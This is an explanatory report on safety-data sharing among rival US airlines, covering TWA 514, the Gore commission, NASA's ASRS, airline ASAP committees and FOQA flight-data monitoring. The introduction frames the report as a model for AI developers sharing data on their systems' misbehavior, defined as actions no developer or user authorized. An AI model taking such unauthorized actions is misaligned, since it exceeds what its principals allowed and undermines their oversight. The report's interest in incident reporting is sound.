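# Safety data sharing among competing airlines, and whether AI developers could do the same

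## Why competing airlines share safety information

Airlines in the United States compete for the same passengers, but they also share a good deal of information about what goes wrong on their flights. Pilots and mechanics report their own mistakes. Airlines analyze recordings from ordinary flights and send much of that data, under agreed protections, to a common database. Company safety staff, union representatives and government officials study the results together and agree on changes, which each airline then makes voluntarily. The reasons this arrangement works for airlines go back to a handful of crashes, and they largely determine whether the companies that build the most capable AI models could do something similar with data on their systems' misbehavior (actions that no developer or user authorized).

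### The parties and their terms

The airlines take part alongside the manufacturers of their aircraft. Pilots and air traffic controllers take part through their unions, such as the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). The unions matter because their members are the ones who could lose a job or a license because of what is in the data.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so it can punish airlines for errors and make errors itself. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. The space agency NASA runs a national system for confidential reports, and MITRE, a non-profit organization, operates the pooled database. Both hold data that rivals and regulators would not readily entrust to each other. Each is a trusted third party, neither a competitor nor the enforcement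 authority.

In this report, an accident is an event that kills or injures people or does serious damage. An incident is a less serious safety event, and a near miss is an incident that could have become an accident. A precursor is a measurable event or condition that tends to come before a particular kind of accident. For example, flying an approach too fast is a precursor to running off the end of the runway. Airlines mostly share information about incidents and precursors because accidents are rare.

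### TWA Flight 514

On the morning of December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was flying from Indianapolis to Washington via Columbus, Ohio. The crew diverted to Dulles because high crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), a controller cleared the flight for its approach to runway 12 while it was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from the airport, but set no minimum altitude for the distance in between.

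The captain took the clearance to mean he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown on the side-view diagram of his approach chart. The overhead view on the same chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for one of the routes into the area. The captain noticed that figure, discussed it with his crew and decided it did not apply to them. The controller expected the crew to keep to the altitudes on the chart. The aircraft sank slightly below 1,800 feet in cloud and turbulence and struck the west slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at an elevation of about 1,670 feet. All 85 passengers and 7 crew members died.

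About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same descent on that approach and landed safely. In January 1974, their airline had started an internal program that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without fear of punishment from the company. After landing, the crew worked out that they had been at 1,800 feet far too early, some 25 miles from the airport's radio beacon, and they reported it. Their captain had believed, as the TWA captain later did, that the clearance allowed him to descend at once to 1,800 feet. He had taken that figure from the side view and overlooked the higher minimum, which the TWA captain noticed but dismissed.

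The airline looked into the report fairly carefully. A representative contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future issue this clearance at about 30 miles and would watch the flights on radar when their other duties allowed. The airline also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA or change its procedures. It did send its own crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

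The investigators called it "most unfortunate" that the incident had not led to open reporting and an investigation, which might have brought the notice to other airlines' crews. They did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies it as United and adds that in 1974 the industry had no generally accepted way to spread such a warning quickly.

Others had seen the ambiguity years before, so this was not simply a case of one company keeping a warning to itself. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA about clearances that gave no altitude, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it the following June. The NTSB accordingly listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the contributing causes. TWA knew about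 the general problem, but not that a qualified crew had recently taken such a clearance, on this particular approach, as permission to go straight down to 1,800 feet.

Nobody can say whether that knowledge would have saved Flight 514, since its captain had the correct minimum altitude in front of him and decided it didn't apply. But a specific warning might have made him query the clearance by radio. Another crew did so at Dulles about half an hour before the crash. They asked the controller for the minimum altitude at their position, accepted an offer of radar guidance and landed without trouble.

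The board split three to two over the cause. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend on unclear procedures, which had left pilots and controllers misunderstanding each other's responsibilities. The two dissenters saw no confusion over terms. They thought the controller had failed to give an altitude restriction that his handbook required, and that the pilot should have either stayed above the charted minimum or asked. Circulating United's notice more widely could have helped on either account, since it told pilots to check the minimums before descending.

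Witnesses at the public hearing also said that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and urged the FAA to offer immunity to people who reported hazards. The FAA announced a reporting program in May 1975 and that August put NASA in charge of running it, as a third party with no power to penalize pilots. The program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA also ordered airlines to fit ground proximity warning systems, which alert a crew when the aircraft is getting dangerously close to terrain. ALPA's *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025) counts that order among the most significant results of the investigation, in which the union took part.

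### The crashes of 1996 and the commission of 1997

Two more disasters widened the effort from single warnings to the overall accident rate. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed 110 people. On July 17, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island and killed 230. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, called a safety summit and declared a goal of zero accidents (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2007).

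Eight days after the TWA crash, President Clinton announced a commission under Vice President Al Gore and asked it to deal with security first. Its early recommendations concerned measures such as explosives detection. But the first recommendation in the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) is about safety, a national goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. A second commission, which Congress had mandated, recommended the same cut by 2007, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Duke's *Safer Skies Position Report* (2003) gives the baseline as the rates for 1994 to 1996, a period that includes both crashes.

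The commission was responding to an accident rate in US commercial aviation that had stopped falling. The rate had dropped steeply between 1950 and 1970, then stayed low but flat for two decades, at about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. Traffic kept growing, and the FAA expected more than 800 million passengers a year by 2007, so a constant accident rate would mean more crashes. Boeing projected that unless the worldwide rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015. The fivefold target had weaker support, since it rested on the confidence of safety experts at the FAA and NASA that such a reduction was possible with the right resources and focus.

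Sixty new airlines had started service since 1992, and the commission said that relying on the FAA's hands-on inspections to reach the goal was neither realistic nor desirable. It wanted the government to set goals, work with industry on how to meet them, and reserve the full force of the law for companies that would not cooperate. The commission could point to recent examples of such cooperation. Boeing had agreed to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s before any rule required it, and in December 1996 most of the major airlines had volunteered to put smoke detectors in cargo holds, which ended a deadlock of nearly ten years.

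The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security thought that the people who work in the system were the best source of information about incidents. It found their reports scattered among separate collections that duplicated one another or did not connect. It recommended that the FAA work with the aviation community on standard safety databases that could be shared across the industry and would cover air traffic control as well as airlines.

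### Why rivals treat safety as precompetitive

Precompetitive work is work that rivals do jointly because none of them competes on it. Airlines treat safety this way, while still competing on fares, schedules and service.

Airlines share safety information largely because they face the same hazards. They fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, under the same controllers and often with the same charts. A misleading diagram of the Dulles approach endangered every airline that landed there, and a weakness in the 737's rudder endangers every airline that flies the 737. Any airline may discover a hazard that also threatens its competitors, so each can benefit from what the others find. Keeping such a discovery secret brings little commercial advantage, because an airline cannot sell a safer approach to Dulles than the one every airline uses.

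Airlines also share safety information because each has few accidents of its own to study. At 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, an airline with half a million departures a year would go more than six years, on average, between fatal accidents, and the next would probably have a different cause. The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) says that commercial accidents are few and have no common causes, so the industry needs more data points, which it gets from reports and recordings covering millions of ordinary flights.

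Airlines also don't want safety to become a selling point, because the public is afraid of flying and an airline that advertises its own safety reminds customers that flying can kill them. Robert Crandall, the chairman of American Airlines, told the Gore commission, "We would like the public to take safety and security as a given." When Reno Air began telling passengers after the ValuJet crash that it operated the newest fleet in the country, Mead Jennings, reporting for FlightGlobal, called the announcements an unusual step. Kit Darby, who ran an information service for pilots, said in Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* that people want to leave when it suits them, at a cheap price, and historically have not thought about safety. That is one man's impression, but it fits with how airlines sell tickets.

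The argument from fear is usually that a crash at one airline hurts them all. Economists have tested this mostly with share prices, which respond within a day and reflect all the consequences investors expect, including lost bookings, lawsuits and new regulation. The shares of the airline that crashes typically fall modestly. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) cites a study of 138 accidents between 1962 and 2003, which found that the airline's shares fell by around 2.8 percent on the first full business day after a major crash, and by more when more people died. ValuJet was an exception, losing 27 percent of its market value in the week after its accident, according to Time.

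Studies have found that a crash can both hurt and help rival airlines. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) measured how far the markets of airlines that had not crashed overlapped with those of the airline that had. If frightened passengers simply change airlines, the closest competitors should gain most, whereas every airline should lose something if passengers fly less altogether. The data supported both effects. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares fell after crashes that killed many people and rose after those that killed few.

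ValuJet shows how unevenly the effects can fall. The Los Angeles Times' *Investor Jitters Bring ValuJet Stock Down* gives closing prices just after the crash, from which the following changes can be worked out:

| Airline or parent company | Position | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | start-up | down about 9% |
| Western Pacific | start-up | down about 4.5% |
| Delta | established, direct competitor of ValuJet | up about 4% |
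| UAL (United) | established | up about 3% |
| AMR (American) | established | up about 3% |

Prices on a single day are weak evidence, but Nethercurtt and Pruitt (1997), in *Touched by tragedy*, found the same pattern in a formal analysis that also covered the FAA's shutdown of ValuJet and the airline's return to service. Shareholders of other low-cost airlines took large losses, while shareholders of the major airlines made statistically significant gains. The damage to small carriers also lasted. Aviation Strategy's *US new entrants are bouncing back* reports that start-up activity in the United States almost stopped for more than two years, though it attributes this to a combination of weaker demand, tougher regulation, scarce capital and a shortage of used aircraft.

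Manufacturers can profit from a rival's trouble as well. Martins, Cró and Moutinho studied eight incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024 and found that Boeing's shares fell while those of Airbus and Embraer rose. They found no significant effect on airline shares.

So the claim that one airline's crash hurts every airline is only partly true, and it is weakest for a large, established carrier when a small competitor fails. That claim alone does not explain why Delta or United should share anything with a small carrier like ValuJet. Shared exposure to the same hazards is a stronger reason. An airline that withheld a warning, hoping to gain from someone else's accident, would be betting that the accident would be small and would happen to a competitor. It can control neither, and the airlines with the most to gain from a rival's misfortune are often the big ones, whose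 own aircraft encounter the same hazard most often.

### How the parts connect

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) outlines the present system from the regulator's side. Employees file reports with NASA's ASRS or their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Recorders on ordinary flights supply data for Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), a routine search for flights that strayed outside normal limits. A pooled program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), combines these sources with government data. According to the program, ASIAS began in 2007 with seven airlines and now has agreements with more than 220 operators, including private and helicopter operators.

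The findings go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which industry and government set up in 1997 to pursue the 80 percent target. Ten years later, CAST reported a cut of 83 percent. Its members choose safety measures by consensus and carry them out voluntarily. Safety staff from airlines, manufacturers, unions and government also meet twice a year at InfoShare to compare problems and remedies.

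Sharing safety data depends on people handing over information that could be used against them. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security said that neither employees nor companies would supply such data if it might expose trade secrets, get someone fired, bring an enforcement action or create a liability. Congress had just passed a law to shield certain voluntarily submitted data from public disclosure. The commission wanted the FAA to implement it quickly and check after a year whether the protection was strong enough.

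## Confidential reports from pilots and other staff

Airline employees in the United States can report safety problems through two programs that protect them in different ways, and the same report often goes to both. The national Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from anyone in aviation, and NASA removes the names before passing on what it learns. An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) belongs to a single airline, where a committee from the company, the union and the FAA decides what to do about each report.

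In a hypothetical case, a controller clears an airliner to descend to 11,000 feet. The first officer enters 10,000 into the autopilot, and the captain doesn't catch the mistake. The controller sees the aircraft pass 10,600 feet and tells the crew to climb back. No other aircraft is near, but the crew has broken a federal rule by leaving its assigned altitude, and the FAA could suspend both pilots' licenses. The captain writes a report that evening.

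### Why the reports go to NASA

When the FAA started its own reporting program in the spring of 1975, it promised on the form not to take disciplinary action over a covered incident reported within five days. But a pilot who accepted the offer had to describe his own mistake to the agency that could suspend his license, and trust it to keep its word. The promise was a weak response to the fear of punishment that witnesses had described at the Flight 514 hearing.

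According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular with the program's current terms, the FAA brought in NASA because it had concluded that the program would work much better if NASA received and analyzed the raw reports. The FAA expected this to keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. It still pays for most of the program. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, and received about 400 reports a month at first.

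### From the form to the public database

NASA has separate reporting forms for pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. A pilot fills in an identity strip with her name and contact details and describes what happened in her own words. She can send the form online or by post.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff stamp each report with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts include active and retired pilots, retired controllers and mechanics. They look first for crimes and accidents, which the program does not cover. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.

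The captain's report involves neither, so the analysts sort it by type and decide how much further work it deserves. One of them may phone her to ask, for example, whether another number in the controller's instruction could have caused the mix-up. After the analysis, NASA sends the identity strip back to her as a receipt, keeps no copy, deletes other identifying details and destroys the original report. The report is confidential while NASA knows who wrote it, and becomes anonymous once the strip has gone back. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

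If a report describes a hazard that somebody could fix, the analysts send an alert, without names, to the organization responsible, though NASA cannot order anyone to act. In 2023 an alert about markings at Los Angeles International Airport led the airport to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for part of the taxiway system. Another alert concerned two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA agreed to correct them. A third, about ramp procedures at Charlotte, turned out to involve a ramp controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions.

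Most reports go no further than the first sorting. Fewer than 20 percent enter the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Analysts combine reports about the same event into one record and add codes that make it searchable. Anyone can then read the accounts through NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, but NASA does not verify them. If the captain's report enters the database, readers will see her account and perhaps the first officer's, but no finding of what happened.

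NASA gave its latest totals in April 2026, in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It had received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and issued more than 8,150 alerts, and it now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month. February 2026 was a little quieter:

| Who reported | Reports received |
|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 |
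| Flight attendants | 1,302 |
| Military and other | 672 |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 |
| Mechanics | 260 |
| Dispatchers | 233 |
| **Total** | **8,846** |

NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports it received. Airports were the most common subject, with 13.

### The penalty waiver

The captain has two protections against the FAA. One is a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which forbids the agency to use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except for information about crimes and accidents. This alone would do little for her, because the controller saw the deviation. As the aviation magazine Air Facts explains, the FAA never receives the report but usually has other information that prompts it to investigate.

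The waiver covers that situation. The FAA treats the filing of a report as a sign of a constructive attitude. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if all of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
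3. No FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of the aviation statute or regulations during the five years before the event.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned identity strip is her proof for the last condition. NASA keeps no copy, so she had better not lose it.

The 10-day reporting deadline once caused trouble for pilots who didn't know they had done anything wrong. The pilots' association AOPA describes inspectors calling several weeks after a flight, when the deadline had passed. Many FAA officials still accepted a report if the pilot filed it promptly after the call, and the agency wrote that practice into its circular in 2011.

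If the FAA records a violation, the captain cannot use the waiver again for five years. The first officer must file his own report to get the same protection. The waiver does not bind the pilots' employer, which could still discipline them. It also has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports, because it appears in an advisory circular that the FAA says does not have the force of law. Controllers have a separate program.

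### How an airline's own program works

ASAP involves the employer as well as the regulator. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, the agency published its first ASAP circular in January 1997, and an early test covered only the pilots of one airline. By January 2009, 73 airlines were taking part under 172 agreements, including 66 for pilots, 44 for dispatchers, 43 for mechanics and 14 for flight attendants.

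Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding between the airline, the FAA and, if there is one, the employees' union. Its standard terms come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). Any party can leave at any time and for any reason, though reports already in progress remain protected.

The reports go to an event review committee made up of one airline manager, one union representative and one FAA inspector. They decide by consensus whether to accept a report and what corrective action to recommend. Each member must find the result acceptable, even if it isn't the one they would have preferred. Their superiors are not supposed to overrule them, and the FAA warns that a program will fail if that happens. When the three cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA inspector alone decides whether to accept it.

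Since 2018 the law has presumed that a voluntary report qualifies unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it. The committee excludes reports of:

- reckless conduct, meaning gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it
- intentional violations, with a narrow exception for emergencies in flight
- apparent crimes, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls the "Big Five"
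- events outside the employee's job

It may also exclude a report if the same person repeats a violation that an earlier corrective action addressed. The list of exclusions does not include accidents, although ASRS excludes them.

The captain's altitude deviation was an ordinary slip, so the committee accepts her report. If the first officer hasn't signed it or filed his own, the committee can invite him to do so. If he ignores the invitation, it refers his possible violation to the FAA. Because one pilot's report can expose the other, both have a reason to file.

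The committee might interview the crew and then recommend counseling or a training session on checking altitude entries. Nothing about this should appear in their personnel files or official training records. Once they complete the training to the committee's satisfaction, the FAA takes no action against them. ASAP therefore protects pilots more than the NASA waiver, which still lets the FAA record a violation. If either pilot refuses the training, the committee excludes that pilot's report and refers the event to the FAA.

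The committee may also suspect that the airline's procedures failed to catch the error. It could recommend that both pilots read the new altitude aloud before the aircraft leaves the old one. The airline can adopt, change or reject that recommendation, and if the airline rejects it, the program's manager records the reason. In FAA surveys, 4 of 10 pilot committees in fiscal 2005 and 4 of 12 in 2006 reported that their airline had not carried out at least one recommendation.

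Suppose instead that the controller had noticed nothing. The captain's report would then be the only evidence of the violation, and the FAA would call it a sole-source report. The committee could not reject it for being late. The airline could not discipline her either, because it may not use an ASAP report for that purpose and would have no other evidence. In the original case, the controller's account is independent evidence, so the FAA can investigate based on it, and the airline may discipline the crew over anything it learned separately from the report.

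The FAA also used to send a warning notice or letter of correction if it had independent evidence, but closed accepted sole-source reports without action. In October 2015 it stopped taking such administrative action on any accepted report. The agency has relaxed its reporting deadline too. AIN (2017), an aviation news service, described a push to report incidents within 24 hours, which the agency planned to loosen. Since 2020 each committee has decided for itself whether to accept a late report.

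An employee whose report is excluded can end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. If the report involves one of the Big Five, the FAA can use all of it as evidence and pass it to the police, and the airline can use it for discipline. If the report is excluded for another reason, the FAA cannot use it as evidence, but it can take the date, flight number and nature of the violation from it and open its own investigation. So a pilot who reports a deliberate shortcut that nobody saw may trigger an investigation into their own conduct. These exclusions keep deliberate rule-breakers out of the program, but they also mean that ASAP will collect much less information about deliberate violations than about honest mistakes.

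### Why the number of reports is not an accident rate

People choose whether to report, so the number of reports depends on their willingness as well as on how often things go wrong. NASA warns that near midair collisions may seem more common in one area just because pilots there know the program better and are more inclined to use it. NASA cannot fully measure these biases, and it treats the number of reports about a type of event as the minimum number that occurred.

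The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Monthly reports to ASRS have grown about 25-fold since 1976, partly because NASA arranges for companies that already collect safety reports to transfer them electronically. In 2009 the FAA estimated that at least 60 percent of the ASRS reports from airline employees were ASAP reports. Totals also follow traffic. They fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

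A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret, because the reports alone can't establish whether safety improved or employees reported less. The Air Charter Safety Foundation helps charter operators run ASAPs, and its reports declined during the first half of 2025. AIN (2025) listed the foundation's possible explanations, which included the season, better compliance, preventive training and lower employee participation. AIN leaned toward lower participation because reports to NASA remained high. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, which counts 2,079 reports on 1,458 events, called the year's decline an encouraging sign that members' safety measures were working. The foundation also promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue."

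The protections influence what people report. A pilot gains most from the waiver when she has broken a rule and thinks somebody saw it. If she first learns of a violation when an inspector calls, she can still file a report within 10 days. Someone who notices a confusing chart but makes no mistake doesn't need the waiver, and the only benefit of reporting is that the chart might be improved. According to AIN, altitude deviations were the most common subject of the charter operators' ASAP reports in 2025. That may be because they happen often, because controllers can see them on radar, or both.

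A captain may report a wrong altitude entry only to protect her license, but the report is still useful because NASA learns about the error. The bias does more harm when people compare airlines or years by counting reports. An airline with an active union and a trusted committee will probably look worse by this measure than one whose staff seldom report problems.

### Labor disputes and the 2009 audit

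ASAP also depends on relations between airlines and their unions. Pilots at four airlines left their programs in the late 2000s because they disagreed with the company over what it could do to someone who filed a report. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes these disputes.

Delta's pilots withdrew from the airline's reporting program in December 2006. Their union objected to the airline giving extra flying tests to pilots who filed reports and, according to Delta's managers, thought that even interviewing them was inappropriate. The program resumed in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. At American, the airline and the union could not agree on limits to the company's power to discipline a pilot for an event it had learned about independently of the pilot's report. Pilots at US Airways and its smaller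 competitor Comair also left. By the time the auditors reported, US Airways had restored its program and American was restoring its own.

ALPA told the auditors that many pilots saw any corrective action after a report as punitive. A pilot may see an extra flying test as punishment even if the company regards it as training, because failing one can threaten a career. But the airline can hardly ignore a report that suggests a pilot needs help. The terms of the memorandum cannot settle this disagreement, because ASAP works by replacing punishment with corrective action and some pilots do not accept that the two are different.

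The audit stemmed from the death of a contract mechanic in El Paso on January 16, 2006. He was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine at the gate. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for the event to be included in their airline's ASAP, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's member, a former pilot for the same airline, first saw the report at the committee's meeting a week after the accident. When another FAA inspector complained about the decision through a confidential hotline, the member gave a copy of the complaint to the airline and the union.

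The inspector who complained thought the pilots had been reckless. The committee found no intentional disregard for safety, and the FAA sent each pilot a letter of warning. The NTSB later listed the airline's insufficient training of contract mechanics among the contributing factors, along with the airport's failure to circulate a ban on running engines above idle near the terminal. The FAA recommended fining the airline $55,000.

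The Office of Inspector General concluded that unclear guidance had left ASAP open to abuse. Some participants treated it as an amnesty and thought any corrective action was inappropriate. The auditors drew partly on FAA surveys that asked committees whether outsiders saw the process as "get out of jail free". Five of 10 committees said yes in fiscal 2005, 2 of 12 in 2006 and 1 of 4 in 2007. These samples are too small to show a trend, but the walkouts at Delta and American suggest that participants did misunderstand the program.

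The auditors also found that the FAA learned little from ASAP beyond the level of the individual airline. One airline produced 310 reports in a quarter, and the FAA's local office passed on three safety improvements and nothing about the rest. Confidentiality rules prevented the auditors from examining the airlines' reports, so they couldn't tell how many other accidents had entered the program. They argued that recurring problems, such as missed checklist items, meant the program was not working. That goes too far, since people will keep missing checklist items and a healthy program will keep receiving reports of them. Their criticism that inspectors did not follow up on recurring problems is stronger.

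The audit made eight recommendations. The FAA agreed with seven, which included giving its committee members the reports promptly, training them to be impartial, making clear that ASAP was not an amnesty, and building a central database for national trends. It accepted only part of the first recommendation, agreeing to clarify what counted as intentional disregard for safety but refusing to exclude accidents from ASAP. The FAA argued that employees trusted ASAP, so they might be more candid there than with investigators, and that a committee could correct a problem long before the NTSB finished its work.

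The Inspector General's office replied that aviation professionals would understand their duty to be candid with a federal investigator. This was a weak answer, since ASAP exists because people are not reliably candid with officials who can punish them. The office also noted, more convincingly, that NTSB teams usually arrive within hours, question witnesses at once and publish findings as they go. Accidents are also the only events that the authorities will hear about anyway, so the protection produces less new information about them than about other events.

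The FAA promised to revise its ASAP circular by the end of 2010 but did not replace it until March 2020. The new version defines intentional and reckless conduct, and accidents are still eligible for the program. The auditors had wanted employees to understand that a report could still lead to administrative action by the FAA. The FAA agreed, but under the current rules an accepted report leads to none.

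## Routine monitoring of flight data

Pilots who fly an approach too fast may not notice, or may not report it, but the aircraft records its speed either way. An airline's Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) program searches these recordings for such flights. European regulators call this flight data monitoring. The main American guide is the FAA's advisory circular AC 120-82, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004).

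### From the recorder to the airline's analysts

Every airliner has to carry a flight data recorder that can survive a crash. For FOQA, airlines commonly add a quick access recorder, which stores data on a card or disk that mechanics can easily remove. Some of these devices record more than 2,000 parameters, such as airspeed, roll angle, engine speed and flap position. They normally record most parameters once per second. An airline can raise that rate for brief events, such as the jolt of a touchdown, whose peak could otherwise fall between two readings.

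Mechanics usually swap the card or disk during a scheduled maintenance check, every 3 to 20 days. They mail the used one to the airline's FOQA office or transmit its contents over a network. Aircraft can also send the data wirelessly, which was new when the FAA wrote its circular. An average aircraft then produced about 7.2 megabytes a day, and the FAA warned airlines that without storage plans they would soon be "awash in data".

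Software at the office converts the recording into usable figures and checks the flight against a list of events. The airline sets each event's definition and limit to suit the aircraft type and its own procedures. *Annex II to ED Decision 2021/005/R* (2021), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), advises airlines to choose events that cover the risks of leaving the runway, losing control, colliding with another aircraft and hitting terrain. The FAA's suggested list also includes events that don't concern the pilots' flying, such as long delays in holding patterns and jolts on the ground that can reveal defects in runways and taxiways.

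An analyst then has to decide whether each event was real. A faulty sensor can produce a false event, as can an error in the data map, the file that specifies where each parameter sits in the recording. An event can also be false when the data are correct. For example, an aircraft that lines up with one runway and then moves across to land on a parallel one will appear to have strayed far from its course, even though its crew intended the move. The FAA says this checking takes much longer than airlines expect. It estimates that a new program needs three to six months between its first recordings and its official start.

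### What counts as an exceedance

An exceedance is a recorded moment at which a flight crosses a preset limit. Its definition has up to four parts:

- a parameter, *x*
- a limit, *L*
- a minimum duration, *d*
- a flight phase or range of heights, *W*, in which the limit applies

The software records an exceedance if *x* stays above *L* for at least *d* while the aircraft is within *W*. If the danger is a low value, such as too little speed, *x* has to stay below *L* instead.

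For a fast approach, the parameter is the aircraft's airspeed minus VREF, its reference speed for landing, which depends on its weight. The FAA suggests separate limits for different height ranges, including one from 500 feet down to 50 feet, but lets the airline choose the number of knots. An airline could use the limit from the Flight Safety Foundation (2000), an international non-profit organization, whose criteria for a stable approach include a speed no more than 20 knots above VREF. Under these criteria, an approach in good visibility should be stable by 500 feet above the airport, and the crew must abandon the landing immediately if the approach becomes unstable below that height.

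Suppose an airline adopts that limit between 500 and 50 feet and requires at least three consecutive readings above it. One of its aircraft has a VREF of 135 knots and is descending at 700 feet per minute. This hypothetical recording begins as it passes 500 feet:

| Seconds | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Knots above VREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 158 | 23 |
| 1 | 488 | 158 | 23 |
| 2 | 477 | 157 | 22 |
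| 3 | 465 | 157 | 22 |
| 4 | 453 | 156 | 21 |
| 5 | 442 | 155 | 20 |
| 6 | 430 | 154 | 19 |

The first five readings are above the limit, so the software records one exceedance. If the airline's aircraft flew 20,000 approaches that quarter, the software might record 132 such exceedances. If analysts then rejected 12 as false, 120 valid exceedances would remain, or 6 per 1,000 approaches.

That rate depends heavily on where the airline puts the limit. The same 20,000 approaches might give these results:

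| Limit | Approaches above it | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VREF + 10 knots | 3,000 | 150 |
| VREF + 15 knots | 700 | 35 |
| VREF + 20 knots | 120 | 6 |
| VREF + 25 knots | 20 | 1 |

Lowering the limit from 20 knots to 15 would make the airline's rate almost six times higher without any pilot flying differently. The required duration matters too. If the airline required six consecutive readings instead of three, the flight in the first table would not count.

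The FAA tells airlines to document every change to a definition, because a trend that mixes old and new definitions may be of little use. An airline that has kept its old recordings can test them again under the new definition, but the FAA notes that some airlines may keep only a small part of their data. Two airlines with different limits can't usefully compare their rates either. However, *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes benchmarks that let members of the pooled ASIAS program compare their own data with an industry aggregate.

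Airlines often set more than one limit for the same parameter. In the FAA's example, the software counts every roll beyond 45 degrees, but a roll of 60 degrees or more may lead to a closer investigation or a call to the crew.

A count of exceedances leaves out flights that stayed just inside the limit. Airlines can also take a measurement, such as the speed at 500 feet, on every flight and study the distribution. If the average rose from 5 knots above VREF to 9 over a year, the airline could see that its crews were flying faster before many of them crossed the 20-knot limit. Guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, asks for both techniques and describes the second as a way to define normal practice.

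### From trends to training and procedures

A monitoring team from the airline and the pilots' union reviews the results, once a month in the FAA's sample plan. The FAA says combined data from many flights have proved more useful for finding the causes of systemic problems than a detailed look at one flight. For example, the team might compare descent rates below 2,000 feet at different airports. If every aircraft type descends unusually fast at one airport, the arrival procedure or the controllers' instructions may be responsible. If only one type does, the airline would look first at that aircraft and its pilots' training.

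The team can recommend a change to training, operating procedures or maintenance, and the airline records its decision. It then keeps measuring the same event to see whether the change worked. Staff reports are much less reliable for this purpose, because the number of reports can fall even if the event is just as common.

The published evidence that FOQA has worked is weaker than this method could provide. An FAA demonstration program that began in 1995 concluded that FOQA provided objective safety information not available from any other source. According to the 2004 circular, airlines with such programs agree that they have prevented serious incidents and accidents, and British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines had more than 20 years of experience with them. But the circular gives no figures from before and after a change, and it says that putting a dollar value on the accidents FOQA prevented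 is almost impossible.

Even good figures would need careful interpretation. Suppose an airline flies 2,000 approaches per quarter to one airport and finds 24 fast ones. It retrains its crews and finds 14 the next quarter, so the rate falls from 12 per 1,000 to 7. If the training had done nothing, a fall at least that large would still happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. And if the airline chose that airport because it had the worst rate of the quarter, the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The airline would need several more quarters of data, or a comparison with similar airports where it had changed nothing, before it could credit the training.

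### The gatekeeper

FOQA covers every recorded flight, so it captures pilots' mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. Pilots can choose whether to file a report, but their flights are recorded regardless. AVweb's *FOQA* lists uses of the data that worried pilots and airlines, including FAA enforcement, public disclosure and lawsuits. Pilots also had to consider what their employers might do with a record of every landing.

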